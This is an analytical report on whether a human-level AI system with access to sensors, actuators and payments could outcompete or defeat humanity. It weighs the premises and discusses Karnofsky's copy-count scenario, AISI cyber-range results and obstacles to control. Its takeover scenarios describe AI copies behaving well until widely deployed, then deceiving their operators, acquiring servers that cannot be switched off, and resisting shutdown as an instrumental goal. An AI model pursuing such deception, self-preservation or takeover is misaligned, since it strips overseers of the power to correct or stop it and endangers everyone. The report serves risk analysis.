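# Could an AI system connected to many sensors and actuators outcompete humans if it intended to?

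## What does the argument claim?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems will cause human extinction or some other permanent ruin of humanity's future. The novelist Samuel Butler wrote in 1863 that machines would in time hold supremacy over the world, and in 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing expected intelligent machines to take control at some stage. Many modern versions of the argument assume a machine far more intelligent than any person. A more modest version claims that an AI system roughly as capable as skilled people could outcompete humans if it came to intend that and could use enough of the world's cameras, databases, machines and bank accounts. It also claims that existing technology would be enough for this, and that the system would need neither a drive for self-preservation nor the ability to improve itself to be dangerous.

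### Terms

A sensor is any channel that gives a system information about the world, such as a camera or a database feed. An actuator is any channel through which a system changes the world. Actuators include robot arms and valves, but also payments and instructions to people, since a system without a body can still hire a courier. A system's access consists of the sensors and actuators it can actually use, so a water company's pumps are not part of it if they are online but the system can't control them.

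A capable system is an AI system that can plan and carry out long tasks about as well as skilled people; a superhuman system does this better. Intent is a stable tendency to choose actions because they bring about a certain outcome. A chess program that plays for checkmate has intent in this sense, whether or not it is conscious or dislikes its opponent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, also set aside hatred and consciousness. They argue that a system's effects depend on what it can do, which actions it has permission to take, who uses it and what safeguards surround it.

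An AI system would outcompete humans if it used force, trade or politics to take the resources or decisions on which their survival or control depends. Killing humans is different from outcompeting them because, as a blog post by the research group AI Impacts points out, both sides can lose a conflict. An AI system that killed everyone on Earth would probably doom itself too, unless AI systems already had enough machinery to maintain and reproduce themselves without people.

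### The premises

With these definitions the argument has five premises and a conclusion.

1. Capability: some AI system can plan and carry out long tasks at about the level of skilled people.
2. Access: that system can use enough sensors and actuators to affect the resources and decisions on which people depend.
3. Sufficiency of existing technology: given such access, the machines, networks and weapons of today are enough, and the system does not have to invent new ones.
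4. Intent: the system comes to choose actions because they take those resources or decisions away from humans, whether as its final goal or as a means to something else.
5. Failure of human countermeasures: people do not stop the system, or undo what it has done, in time.

Conclusion: the system outcompetes humans.

The argument is a conditional claim that an AI system could outcompete humans if it had the capability, access and intent. Someone can accept this while believing that no AI system will ever have that intent, just as an engineer can say that a bridge would fall under a hundred-tonne lorry without expecting one to come. The conclusion depends on existing technology being sufficient and countermeasures failing, so a critic who wants to refute the conditional itself has to dispute one of those two premises.

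Other lists of conditions are more demanding. ITPro's *Why risk analysts think AI now poses a serious threat* quotes Ryan Carey, then a research fellow in AI safety at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, who named superhuman intelligence, extensive autonomy, some resources and novel technology. Carey compared the danger to a handful of modern humans, with some modern equipment, in a world of eight billion other primates. That comparison is persuasive largely because of the equipment. An argument that assumes neither novel technology nor superhuman intelligence has to rely on access instead, since a system that can already operate the pumps, the payment networks and the drones has less need of inventions. Holden Karnofsky has argued in an essay that existing technology would be enough. But the argument then requires a very broad set of connections rather than just "some resources",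 and whether any one system could hold so many of them is a factual question.

### The risk as a product

Probabilities make the conditional easier to handle. Suppose that a capable system already has the access in question. Then, with the vertical bar read as "given",

P(humans are outcompeted) = P(intent) × P(success | intent, access).

As an invented example, if the chance that an AI system would succeed if it intended to is 0.9, and the chance that it intends to is 0.001, the product is 0.0009, or less than one in a thousand. If the chance of intent is 0.1 instead, the product is 0.09, a hundred times larger. So even if we were convinced that an AI system could win, we would know very little about the size of the risk without some idea of how likely the intent is.

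The second factor itself has two parts:

P(success | intent, access) = P(technology suffices | intent, access) × P(countermeasures fail | technology suffices, intent, access).

The argument raises three questions: whether such a system would try to outcompete humans, whether it could succeed if people did nothing, and whether people could prevent it. The overall real-world risk also depends on the probability that a capable system gets access to the sensors and actuators, which is another factor to multiply in. These probabilities depend on one another, because people who suspected bad intent would withhold access, and a system with bad intent might behave well until it had access. Estimating each one separately and multiplying them as if they were independent will therefore give the wrong overall risk.

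Sienicki and Sienicki also warn against multiplying capability, autonomy, access and the other factors in the same way for every route to catastrophe, because different routes have different causes. The product above covers only the route in which the AI system itself has the intent. It leaves out a person who misuses a system that works as designed, and rival companies that each deploy something unsafe because the others are about to.

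For countermeasures they offer a schematic measure which they call the capability–control gap:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t).

The first term stands for the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time t, and the second for the combined capacity of developers, governments, institutions and technical systems to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt what AI systems do. If capability grows faster than control, the gap widens. The equation is a way to organize the question of prevention, but it doesn't answer it. Neither term has an agreed scale, as Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge, and the gap's trend doesn't show whether control is adequate. Existing safeguards may have enough margin to absorb a widening gap, and a constant gap may already have been unsafe at the start.

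### Capability, affordances and goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) give a practical reason to keep capability, access and intent apart: each has its own remedy. They distinguish intelligence, which includes understanding the environment, from agency, the ability to change the world in order to achieve goals. They also list an agent's goals separately from its knowledge and its affordances, which are the actions open to it in its situation and so are close in meaning to access. Developers can reduce a system's cognitive ability by confining its knowledge to one domain, its impact by narrowing the scope of its actions, and its capacity for dangerous schemes by letting it plan only over a short horizon.

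The paper's proposal, Scientist AI, is a highly capable system without goals. It would explain observations and assign probabilities to its explanations, and developers could use it to check actions proposed by other AI systems. Because the proposal is a research plan, it cannot show that very capable systems without goals are feasible. It does show that greater capability does not in itself mean greater intent, and that evidence for each needs to be assessed separately.

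In practice the three tend to arrive together, because the leading AI companies are building generalist agents, which are meant to plan, act and pursue goals across almost every task that people do. Bengio and colleagues think it is very hard to tell how likely such agents are to cause a catastrophe. They argue for caution because the outcome would be severe and nobody has proved it impossible. That is a reason to be careful even without an estimate of P(intent), but it is not a substitute for one.

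### Origins of the argument

The emphasis on connections goes back to an exchange on the website Edge in November 2014. In *The Myth Of AI*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014) called the fear of a machine takeover a misdirection. He asked readers to imagine cheap, 3-D printed assassination drones. In one scenario, teenagers or terrorists send them out; in the other, an AI system takes over the printers and does the same. "The part that causes the problem is the actuator," he said, and society would have to control the drones whoever or whatever sent them.

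Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, replied with a comment entitled "Of Myths and Moonshine". The title alludes to Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic power as moonshine in September 1933, one day before Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction. Russell's concern, as quoted in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk*, is "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". He defines a decision's quality as the expected utility of its outcome, meaning how well the outcome is likely to score on the system's objective. He argues that this objective may not match human values, which are very hard to pin down, and that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to stay in existence and acquire physical and computational resources, because both help it succeed in its task. Russell also describes a highly capable decision maker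 connected to the world's screens and infrastructure, an early statement of the access premise.

Russell described the mechanism mathematically. When a system optimizes a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often set the remaining variables to extreme values. Suppose a system manages a region's electricity to maximize industrial output, and nobody mentioned the river's level. If draining the river yields a little more cooling water, and therefore a little more output, the system drains it. This happens often rather than always because a system has reason to push a neglected variable to an extreme only where doing so helps with the objective. Land, water and energy, all of which people need, help with a great many objectives.

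Lanier was right that without actuators an AI system can do nothing, however clever it is, and anyone making the argument must grant this. But his thought experiment cannot show that the decision maker is unimportant, because he stipulated that the AI system and the terrorists do exactly the same thing. Russell worries about a decision maker that would use the same drones, or the same payment network, differently because it chooses better. Lanier also relied on the fact that no algorithm in 2014 was good enough to run such a campaign, which does not show that later algorithms could not be.

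David Krueger (2023), a machine-learning researcher then at the University of Cambridge, made the argument for a general audience in *Facing AI extinction*, published in *New Scientist*. He argued that human cognitive abilities allowed our species to outcompete others for resources, that many of those species died out, and that AI systems could likewise deprive people of the resources they need to survive. The analogy helps readers imagine this outcome but does little more, because AI systems depend on people to run power stations, and humans had no such dependence on the species they outcompeted.

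Krueger's account of how AI systems would get their access is stronger. He suggested that many people might still choose to deploy a system with a 99 per cent chance of bringing them enormous wealth and power and a 1 per cent chance of slipping out of control and killing everyone. The person deploying it would keep the gains, while everyone would share the loss. If a hundred developers each took that gamble independently, the chance of at least one escape would be about 63 per cent (1 − 0.99^100). Krueger also told ITPro that a system that does basically nothing can be very safe, but that each further power to act makes it more useful. If owners grant those powers themselves, the system doesn't need to break in to get them.

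### Ways to lose and places to end up

Krueger wrote that AI could displace humans economically and, through manipulation, politically. In the economic case, AI-run firms might earn so much more than people do that they outbid them for farmland and electricity, with every sale legal and voluntary. In the political case, a system might persuade legislators to give it charge of budgets and policing on terms that no later legislature could revoke. A system might also outcompete humans by force, for example by seizing control of armed drones and a power grid and cutting off anyone who resisted.

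How people lose is a separate matter from where they end up. For the second, Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three endpoints.

| Endpoint | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | All living humans have disappeared | A pandemic leaves no survivors anywhere |
| Irreversible collapse | Humanity has permanently lost the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilization, though people may remain alive | Scattered groups survive and can never rebuild industry or medicine |
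| Permanent disempowerment | Humanity has permanently lost meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilization and any realistic means of regaining it | People live in comfort, but no election, court or strike can change what AI systems decide |

The argument leads most directly to disempowerment. If a system permanently takes over the decisions that matter, people lose their influence over the future whether or not they survive. The claim that the loss would be permanent still needs a defence. Delegation alone is not disempowerment, since people may keep the right to overrule a system or the means to replace it. A seizure of power that people reverse after ten years is a catastrophe, but it is not any of the three endpoints.

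Showing that AI could cause human extinction requires much more than showing that it could wreck a financial system or start a regional war. Human populations are spread across the globe in very different circumstances, and some could adapt even to extreme disruption. The argument must therefore explain why people could not intervene, survive or adapt.

### The second claim and its two readings

Self-preservation means acting to avoid being shut down or changed. Self-improvement means that an AI system makes itself more capable or builds a more capable successor, and it is recursive when each gain speeds up the next. The claim that a dangerous outcome requires neither can mean two different things.

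On the weak reading, self-preservation can appear without anyone building it in, as an instrumental goal that a system pursues because it helps to reach another goal. Russell holds this view, and Bengio and colleagues consider such goals likely to emerge whatever the initial goal. Sienicki and Sienicki say more cautiously that continued operation could acquire instrumental value, depending on the system and its constraints, but that this does not mean every capable AI must resist intervention. Scientific American's well-known *Don't Fear the Terminator* argues that AI never needed to evolve and so never developed the survival instinct that leads to an impulse to dominate. That may well be true, but it does not rule out the weak reading, because a system without the instinct could still keep itself running for the sake of its task.

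The strong reading is that a dangerous outcome could occur without any self-preserving behaviour. For example, a system might complete an irreversible transfer of authority before anyone tried to switch it off, and then shut down on request. One coherent case like this shows that self-preservation is not strictly necessary, but it doesn't show how common such cases would be. Russell's own argument fits the weak reading better, since he expects a capable system to want to keep running.

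The claim about self-improvement also has a weak and a strong reading. The weak reading is that a system needs no built-in urge or special faculty for improving itself, because it might take up AI research as a means to some other goal. The strong reading is that no self-improvement has to occur at all, because it is enough for human developers to bring a system to the level of skilled people and for other humans to connect it. The strong reading therefore depends on the premise that existing technology suffices. If a system at that level could not win with today's machines, it would first have to become stronger, possibly through self-improvement.

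## How much of the world can software already sense and operate?

The access premise is about control, and being connected to a machine is only part of controlling it. A system controls something when it can observe the thing's state, predict what an action would do, take the action, and observe again to check the prediction. Engineers call this a feedback loop, and every central-heating thermostat and aircraft autopilot runs one.

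### The sensing and acting loop

In a warehouse cold room meant to stay at 4 °C, a thermometer measures the temperature. A model, which may be a single line of arithmetic, predicts how the temperature will change if the compressor runs harder. The controller changes the compressor's speed, and the next reading shows whether the change worked.

Let x_t be the number of degrees by which the room is too warm at minute t, u_t the controller's correction, and w_t a random disturbance, such as an open door, with a typical size of one degree. In a simplified room where the effect of each disturbance lasts until something corrects it,

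x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + w_t.

If the thermometer breaks, the controller has no information about which way to correct, so u_t is zero and the disturbances accumulate. The typical error after t minutes is then √t degrees, or 10 degrees after 100 minutes. With a working thermometer and a controller that removes half of the measured error each minute, the typical error settles at about 1.2 degrees and stays there. Feedback matters more than the number of devices, since adding ten compressors would not reduce the error in the room with the broken thermometer.

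An AI system with the passwords for every valve in a waterworks, but no flow or pressure readings, could cause a flood but could not supply a city with water. Running something takes constant feedback, while breaking it takes little, so the access an AI system needs depends on how it would outcompete people. Cutting off a town's electricity might take one well-placed set of instructions. To earn money from a power station, or hold it for years against its owners, the system would have to keep reading its sensors and adjusting the equipment in response.

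Many feedback loops involve no machinery. A retailer's software changes a price, tracks sales and adjusts the price again, and its only actuator is a number in a database. Software that pays a courier can require a photograph of the parcel on the doorstep. People in a control room can monitor only a limited number of these loops at once. Bengio and colleagues note that AI systems can communicate at high bandwidth and run many instances in parallel, which would let one system monitor thousands of loops where a human team monitors dozens.

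### An inventory of sensors and actuators

*The extinction risk of superintelligent AI*, by the campaign group PauseAI, gives a strong version of the access premise. It argues that a superintelligent system could break into phones and computers and use their sensors to see and hear. The system could also directly control cars, planes and autonomous weapons that are online, and use fake messages and bank transfers to get people to act for it. A phone's microphone and an aircraft are both on this list, but they differ greatly in what an instruction can do and whose permission it needs.

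Sensing the world is easier for software than operating it. Industry estimates put the number of connected devices at around 20 billion in 2025, and forecasters expected the number of surveillance cameras worldwide to pass one billion in 2021. Both figures are rough, and most of the devices can only report data. An electricity meter or a parcel tracker, for example, gives a system more information but little extra ability to act.

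*Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published in September 2026 by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's association, reports that factories had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, more than twice as many as seven years earlier. That is roughly one robot for every 700 workers in the world. Factories installed over 600,000 new robots that year, and the IFR expects 806,000 installations in 2029. China took 59 per cent of the new machines and the United States about 6 per cent, so a system with access to every American factory would still miss most of the world's robots. A typical industrial robot also stands in one place and repeats one job. Software can start it, stop it or change how it moves, but can't make it leave its station.

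Scans of the public internet in 2024 found well over 100,000 reachable industrial control systems, which run equipment such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers. Many more are on private networks that these scans can't reach. Software can also act through people hired online. A 2023 World Bank estimate put the number of online gig workers between 154 million and 435 million, and even the lower figure is thirty times the number of industrial robots.

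| Sensor or actuator | What a software instruction can do | Who must authorise it | What still needs human hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras and other connected sensors | Fetch images, sound, readings or location; turn some cameras | The owner, or the company that hosts the data | Mounting, cleaning and replacing them |
| Industrial robots | Start or stop a stored program; change a path or speed | The factory's operator | Fitting new tools, clearing jams, restarting after a safety stop |
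| Industrial controllers | Open a valve, start a pump or trip a breaker, within set limits | A control-room operator or engineer | Replacing failed parts, resetting some protective devices |
| Vehicles and drones | Set a route and, in self-driving models, drive it | The fleet's operator, and often a regulator | Loading, repairs, recovery after a crash |
| Automated laboratories | Queue an experiment, dispense liquids, read the result | The laboratory; suppliers check some orders | Loading materials, unusual steps, maintenance |
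| Payment systems | Transfer money, settle an invoice, place a trade | The account holder; the bank can delay or block | Almost nothing once the account is open |
| People hired online | Describe a task and pay for it | The person, who can refuse | The whole physical task |

Payments stand out because software can complete the entire action and can use them to hire people for physical work it can't do itself. Such hiring is the most plausible part of PauseAI's claim, since couriers, electricians and laboratory technicians already accept work from people they never meet. But the people hired can observe what they are asked to do, and the system doesn't control them. One odd job may pass without comment, but if a thousand people are hired for odd jobs that serve a single purpose, any of them could ask what it is.

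### A warehouse, step by step

Suppose a warehouse that supplies hospitals is running low on surgical gloves.

1. Counting the stock. A press release on Business Wire describes drones that fly along the aisles, scan barcodes and return to their charging stations without human intervention. Software can do this alone.
2. Deciding how many gloves to order. Software can do this alone from past demand and delivery times.
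3. Ordering and paying. Software can do this alone up to whatever spending limit a manager has set. Above the limit a person has to approve.
4. Unloading the lorry. People still do much of this, because loads arrive mixed, shifted or badly wrapped.
5. Storing the pallets. Mobile robots can do this alone as long as the pallets are undamaged and of a standard size.
6. Picking and packing an order. Robot arms can handle regular boxes, and people take the items that are soft, tangled or oddly shaped.
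7. Clearing a jam. Software can see the jam on a camera and stop the conveyor. A person pulls out the crushed carton and resets the safety stop.
8. Sending the order out. Software can book the carrier and print the label, and a driver takes the goods away.

Software can do at least half of this alone, including nearly all the decisions. The human work may take few hours, but the flow stops without it. As an invented example, if the warehouse moves 10,000 cartons a day along one line and one carton in a thousand jams, somebody has to clear about ten jams a day. With nobody there, the chance of getting through the day without a stoppage is 0.999^10,000, or about one in 22,000. A site can therefore be 99.9 per cent automatic and still depend on its staff, and running it with no people at all is much harder than running it with staff present.

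An AI system would not need to remove the staff to control this warehouse. In many warehouses, workers already follow on-screen instructions about which items to fetch. If the system generated those instructions, it would direct the human steps as well as the automated ones, but only as long as the staff believed the instructions came from the company.

### How well current models operate equipment

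Software already runs most of the machinery in the table. Purpose-built controllers handle tasks such as welding or holding a cold room at 4 °C, so a capable AI system wouldn't have to learn them. It would have to set the controllers' targets, which is office work on a computer. Physical work for which nobody has built a dedicated machine would be harder.

Developers train robot-control models to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR challenge, which set simulated robots 50 long household chores, the winning entry scored 26 per cent, with partial credit for unfinished chores. Entrants had recorded demonstrations of these chores to train on, so they would presumably score lower on unfamiliar ones. The result is a year old and the field moves quickly, so it may understate what current models can do.

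Sales suggest that general-purpose robots have yet to prove themselves at work, though this evidence is indirect, since a good robot can be too expensive to sell. DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja*, a Romanian news report on figures from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), puts worldwide sales of humanoid robots for industrial and professional use at only about 7,000 in 2025, or about one for every 86 industrial robots installed that year. Many were bought to produce training data for AI models rather than to do a job, and carmakers that test humanoids typically have fewer than ten. The IFR's list of trends for 2026, as reported in Process Online's *IFR predicts the top five global robotics trends for 2026*, also treats the reliability and efficiency of humanoids as unproven. Bank of America, which DCNews also quotes, expects 90,000 deliveries in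 2026 and 1.2 million by 2030. If those forecasts are right and the robots can do the work, software will have far more general-purpose robots to operate within a few years.

Results on computer networks are far stronger. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

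In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished it in 3 of 10. These results show that a model can complete the whole sequence without help, but ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. If each attempt is an independent trial, 3 successes fit any true success rate from about 7 to 65 per cent, and 6 successes fit any rate from about 26 to 88 per cent. The ranges overlap so much that the improvement between April and May could be partly luck.

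Systems that check their own results can manage long tasks even when individual steps are fairly unreliable. Suppose a task has 32 steps and each succeeds 95 per cent of the time. Without retries, the chance of finishing is 0.95^32, or 19 per cent. If the system notices each failure and can retry that step once, the chance rises to 92 per cent. This calculation is simplified, because real steps are not independent and some failures cannot be retried.

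Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes another AISI range, Cooling Tower, as a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed it in April because it got stuck in the office-computer sections, so AISI did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts in May. This is the most direct evidence that a 2026 model can get from a computer network to industrial controls by itself, but it comes from a simulation. Reaching the controls is also a shorter task than operating a plant through them for months.

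In both ranges the networks were small and undefended, the model started with a foothold inside, and it was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI said in April that it could not be sure whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack well-defended systems.

A harder test followed within the year. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI switched off the cyber safeguards of the OpenAI models it tested. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median cost of a successful run was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. On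 the same assumption of independent trials, 12 successes out of 12 imply a true success rate above about 73 per cent, which makes luck an unlikely explanation.

A set-up error weakens the result somewhat because it gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they had no login credentials. There was also no human defence team, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, which adds that AISI still regards the findings as the minimum the models can do. Despite its name, Zero Energy simulates the IT network of a fictional company that produces commercial research, so it is evidence about access to computers and data, and only indirectly about power stations.

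Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the test does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today, and gives no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. An AI system seeking access would not need to defeat the best-defended organisations if the equipment it wanted belonged to badly defended ones.

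In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Only six of the tasks behind the estimate were eight hours or longer, and it is unclear whether the faster pace will last. General-purpose robots have not improved at a comparable rate. So for now, a capable AI system is much better at gaining control of the software that runs existing machines than at doing physical work that no machine already does.

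### From connected to controllable

Several obstacles can keep a system from using an online device, and some would hold up better than others against a capable AI system.

Software first needs credentials, and plants commonly keep separate accounts for viewing a machine's state and for changing it. As a result, a system will often be able to see far more than it can control. How it might get around this without permission is part of the question of whether people can keep it out.

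Incompatible programming languages and labels are another obstacle. Each large robot maker has its own programming language, and a controller may label a valve with a code that can't be understood without the plant's drawings. This has protected a good deal of old equipment from attackers who didn't take the time to learn it. It is probably the weakest obstacle for a capable system, which can read manuals and write translation software quickly. Manufacturers are also removing it. Process Online lists among the IFR's trends the merging of information technology, which processes data, with operational technology, which controls physical equipment. Owners want this because robots are more versatile when they can exchange data in real time, but it also makes a route into the office network more likely to lead to the factory floor.

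Delay is harder to remove. If the cold room's controller now corrects the whole measured error every minute, but each reading arrives a minute old, a room that starts 10 degrees too warm will have errors of 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10, 10 in successive minutes. The swings never die out, because each correction is based on the error a minute earlier. Gentler corrections would stop them but slow the response. A few seconds' delay makes no difference to an order of gloves, but it can topple a walking robot or unbalance an electricity grid, so engineers put the fast controllers next to the machine. A distant AI system can still set the targets for those controllers, but it depends on them to reach those targets.

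Mechanical safety devices work without software. A spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure behind it gets too high, whatever the control screen shows, and a fuse melts when the current is too great. Such devices limit the damage that a false instruction can do. They are much less useful against an attacker who only wants to stop the supply, because they usually make a plant safe by shutting it down, and shutting down a hospital's boiler leaves the hospital without heat.

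People can also take over by hand. In December 2015, human attackers remotely opened circuit breakers at Ukrainian electricity substations and cut off about 225,000 customers. Staff regained control by driving to the substations and closing the breakers manually, and power was back within hours. That recovery depended on equipment that still worked by hand and on staff who remembered how to use it. Where a company has replaced both with automation, the same attack would cause a longer outage. In Infosecurity Magazine, Haigh recommends, among other steps, that organisations make sure they can isolate compromised systems while keeping critical services running. Few can do this at short notice unless they have rehearsed it.

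These obstacles don't act on each of the 20 billion devices separately, so the share that one system could control may not be tiny. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including machines at airlines, banks and hospitals. CrowdStrike had one trusted channel to all of them. The accident illustrates how access is distributed, but not how a system would operate the machines, since the update could only disable them and technicians had to repair many by hand. A manufacturer that manages its whole fleet of robots or vehicles from one cloud account has created a similar channel, but to machines with actuators. The number of such channels, and of the organisations that guard them, is a better measure of how far a single AI system could reach than the number of devices online.

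## Could an AI system defeat humanity with technology that already exists?

The argument's third premise is that an AI system that controlled many machines could defeat humanity with today's technology. This would take more than control of the machines, because most of the world's eight billion people live nowhere near an industrial robot. Public warnings often avoid the issue by assuming a much more capable system. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), for example, reported on researchers at Anthropic who fear that rogue superintelligent systems could destroy humanity. A superintelligent system might invent whatever technology it lacked, but a system about as capable as skilled people could not count on doing so and would need some other advantage. Several writers have tried to work out what that advantage could be, all assuming that the system intends to win.

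### Strength in numbers

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made the best-known version of the argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He uses "defeat" to mean that AI systems kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He thinks systems no cleverer than people could do this because there could be so many of them.

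Developers train a model by adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well. This takes an enormous amount of computation, far more than running the finished model does. A company that has just trained a human-level system therefore has enough computers to run a very large number of copies of it.

Engineers measure computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one step of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Let C be the computation that went into training, r the number of FLOP that one copy uses per second, and Y the number of seconds in a year, about 3.16 × 10^7. Then

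copies that can run for a year = C ÷ (r × Y).

Karnofsky takes both inputs from a report by Ajeya Cotra, which estimates the cost of human-level AI from biological benchmarks such as the computing power of the brain. In a footnote he sets C at 10^30 FLOP and r at 10^14 FLOP per second, so that

10^30 ÷ (10^14 × 3.16 × 10^7) ≈ 3.2 × 10^8.

That is about 320 million copies, or "several hundred million" in Karnofsky's words. It is more than a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. These comparisons understate the labour, because a copy can work all 8,760 hours of the year, nearly five times the 1,800 or so that a full-time employee works. Karnofsky also expects the number of copies to grow, since they could earn money and use it to rent more computers.

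He compares the copies to a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilization using only the internet. We would worry about such people even though they had no bodies on Earth. The comparison answers the complaint that software has no arms or legs, but it leaves out the copies' important dependence on humans. They would run in buildings that humans own and supply with electricity, whereas people on another planet would have their own power stations.

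Karnofsky sketches in an appendix how the copies might get around this. At first they would do their jobs well and wait while people spread them through the economy. Some would then obtain property, and servers that nobody could easily switch off, by recruiting human allies or deceiving the company that runs them. They could then make money and build up enough equipment to overpower armies. He calls the sketch speculative and means it only as an example.

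Several steps in the Cold Takes scenario go beyond existing technology, because the AI copies research advanced weapons and build robots to manufacture military equipment. The scenario therefore gives good support to the claim that AI could defeat humanity without superhuman intelligence, but much weaker support to the claim that it could do so with today's machines.

### The calculation with current figures

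Karnofsky's 10^30 FLOP belongs to an imagined training run in about 2036. As of September 2025, the largest run for which the research group Epoch AI had published an estimate used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is two thousand times less. With the same r,

5 × 10^26 ÷ (10^14 × 3.16 × 10^7) ≈ 1.6 × 10^5.

The result is about 160,000 copies running for a year, roughly the workforce of one very large technology company. Because the copies would work longer hours than people, they would do the work of about 770,000 people. For most of the past decade, developers multiplied the computation in their largest training runs by four or five every year. If they keep up that pace, they will reach Karnofsky's figure in about five years, but nobody knows whether they can.

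The estimate of 160,000 copies is probably too low even for today. The formula counts only the computation used in one training run, and AI companies now have far more hardware for serving users than one run requires. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 150,000 top-end chips for a hundred days. In July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would have well over a million chips online by the end of that year. If a million chips each deliver 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second in practice, about a third of their peak speed, they can run 3 million copies at once.

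The value of r may also be too high. A model that uses 100 billion parameters to produce each token (a word or piece of a word) needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. At 50 tokens per second, much faster than anyone talks, it needs 10^13 FLOP per second, a tenth of Karnofsky's figure.

| Computation available | FLOP per second for one copy | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's training run, 10^30 FLOP | 10^14 | 320 million for a year |
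| Largest estimated run, 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 10^14 | 160,000 for a year |
| Largest estimated run, 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 10^13 | 1.6 million for a year |
| A million chips serving users | 10^14 | 3 million at any moment |
| A million chips serving users | 10^13 | 30 million at any moment |

All of these figures leave out memory. José Luis Ricón makes this objection in an appendix to *Set Sail For Fail?*, a 2022 essay on his blog, Nintil. His example is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI supposedly trained on 1,024 chips. Based on computing power alone, those chips could run 125,000 copies. But GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes and each chip holds 32, so only about 90 copies would fit.

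Ricón is right that memory matters, but his figure of 90 is too low. One loaded model can carry on many conversations at once, because the chips process them in batches. Each conversation needs its own memory, nearly 10 gigabytes for a full-length one with GPT-3, which limits the batch size. If half the chips' memory held copies of the model and the other half held conversations, there would be room for about 1,700 conversations, roughly seventy times fewer than the simple division gives. Newer models store conversations much more compactly, so the gap is probably smaller today, but every row of the table should count as an upper limit.

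On current hardware, the copies would amount to the staff of a large company or, at most, the workforce of a medium-sized country. Humans would outnumber them by more than a hundred to one. Karnofsky argues that a population in the same range as humanity's would threaten civilization, and he may be right, but nobody could run that many copies today. Most of the copies on those million chips would also be busy with customers' work, and they would count towards the total only if they shared the intent and could act on it together. Copies of one model are more likely to share an intent than a million people are, because they have the same internal numbers and may well have the same tendencies.

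### Speed, memory and planning

Ricón doesn't think the number of copies matters much. He thinks a single well-organised system would be dangerous enough, and in most of his essay he tries to explain why without relying on anything that sounds like science fiction.

Ricón starts by accepting nearly all of the sceptics' assumptions. In his scenario, there is no nanotechnology beyond what biology can already do, and no scientific discovery transforms the system's power. The system can improve itself a little, but not recursively, and it can manipulate people only as well as the most skilled human con artist. Ricón then supposes that safety research has failed and that the system has the explicit goal of making Earth uninhabitable. He assumes this goal rather than predicting it, so that he can assess the system's chances of success without arguing about why it would try.

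The system still has speed, memory and skill at planning. Ricón imagines a company of Google's size whose employees share their thoughts telepathically, forget nothing and think a hundred times faster than other people. They would do a year's thinking in less than four days. The company would lose nothing to coordination, turnover or office politics, which greatly weaken real companies. Ricón thinks it could threaten humanity's existence, given enough time.

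That may be so, but he defines his system as having a vastly more accurate picture of the world than a human does, at least where competition for resources is concerned, which makes it superhuman in this report's terms. He makes a good case that the danger doesn't depend on miraculous inventions, but he doesn't show that human-level planning would be enough.

Speed also helps less than the factor of a hundred suggests. If a fraction f of a project consists of thinking and the rest is physical work that can't go any faster, then thinking a hundred times faster speeds up the whole project by

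1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/100).

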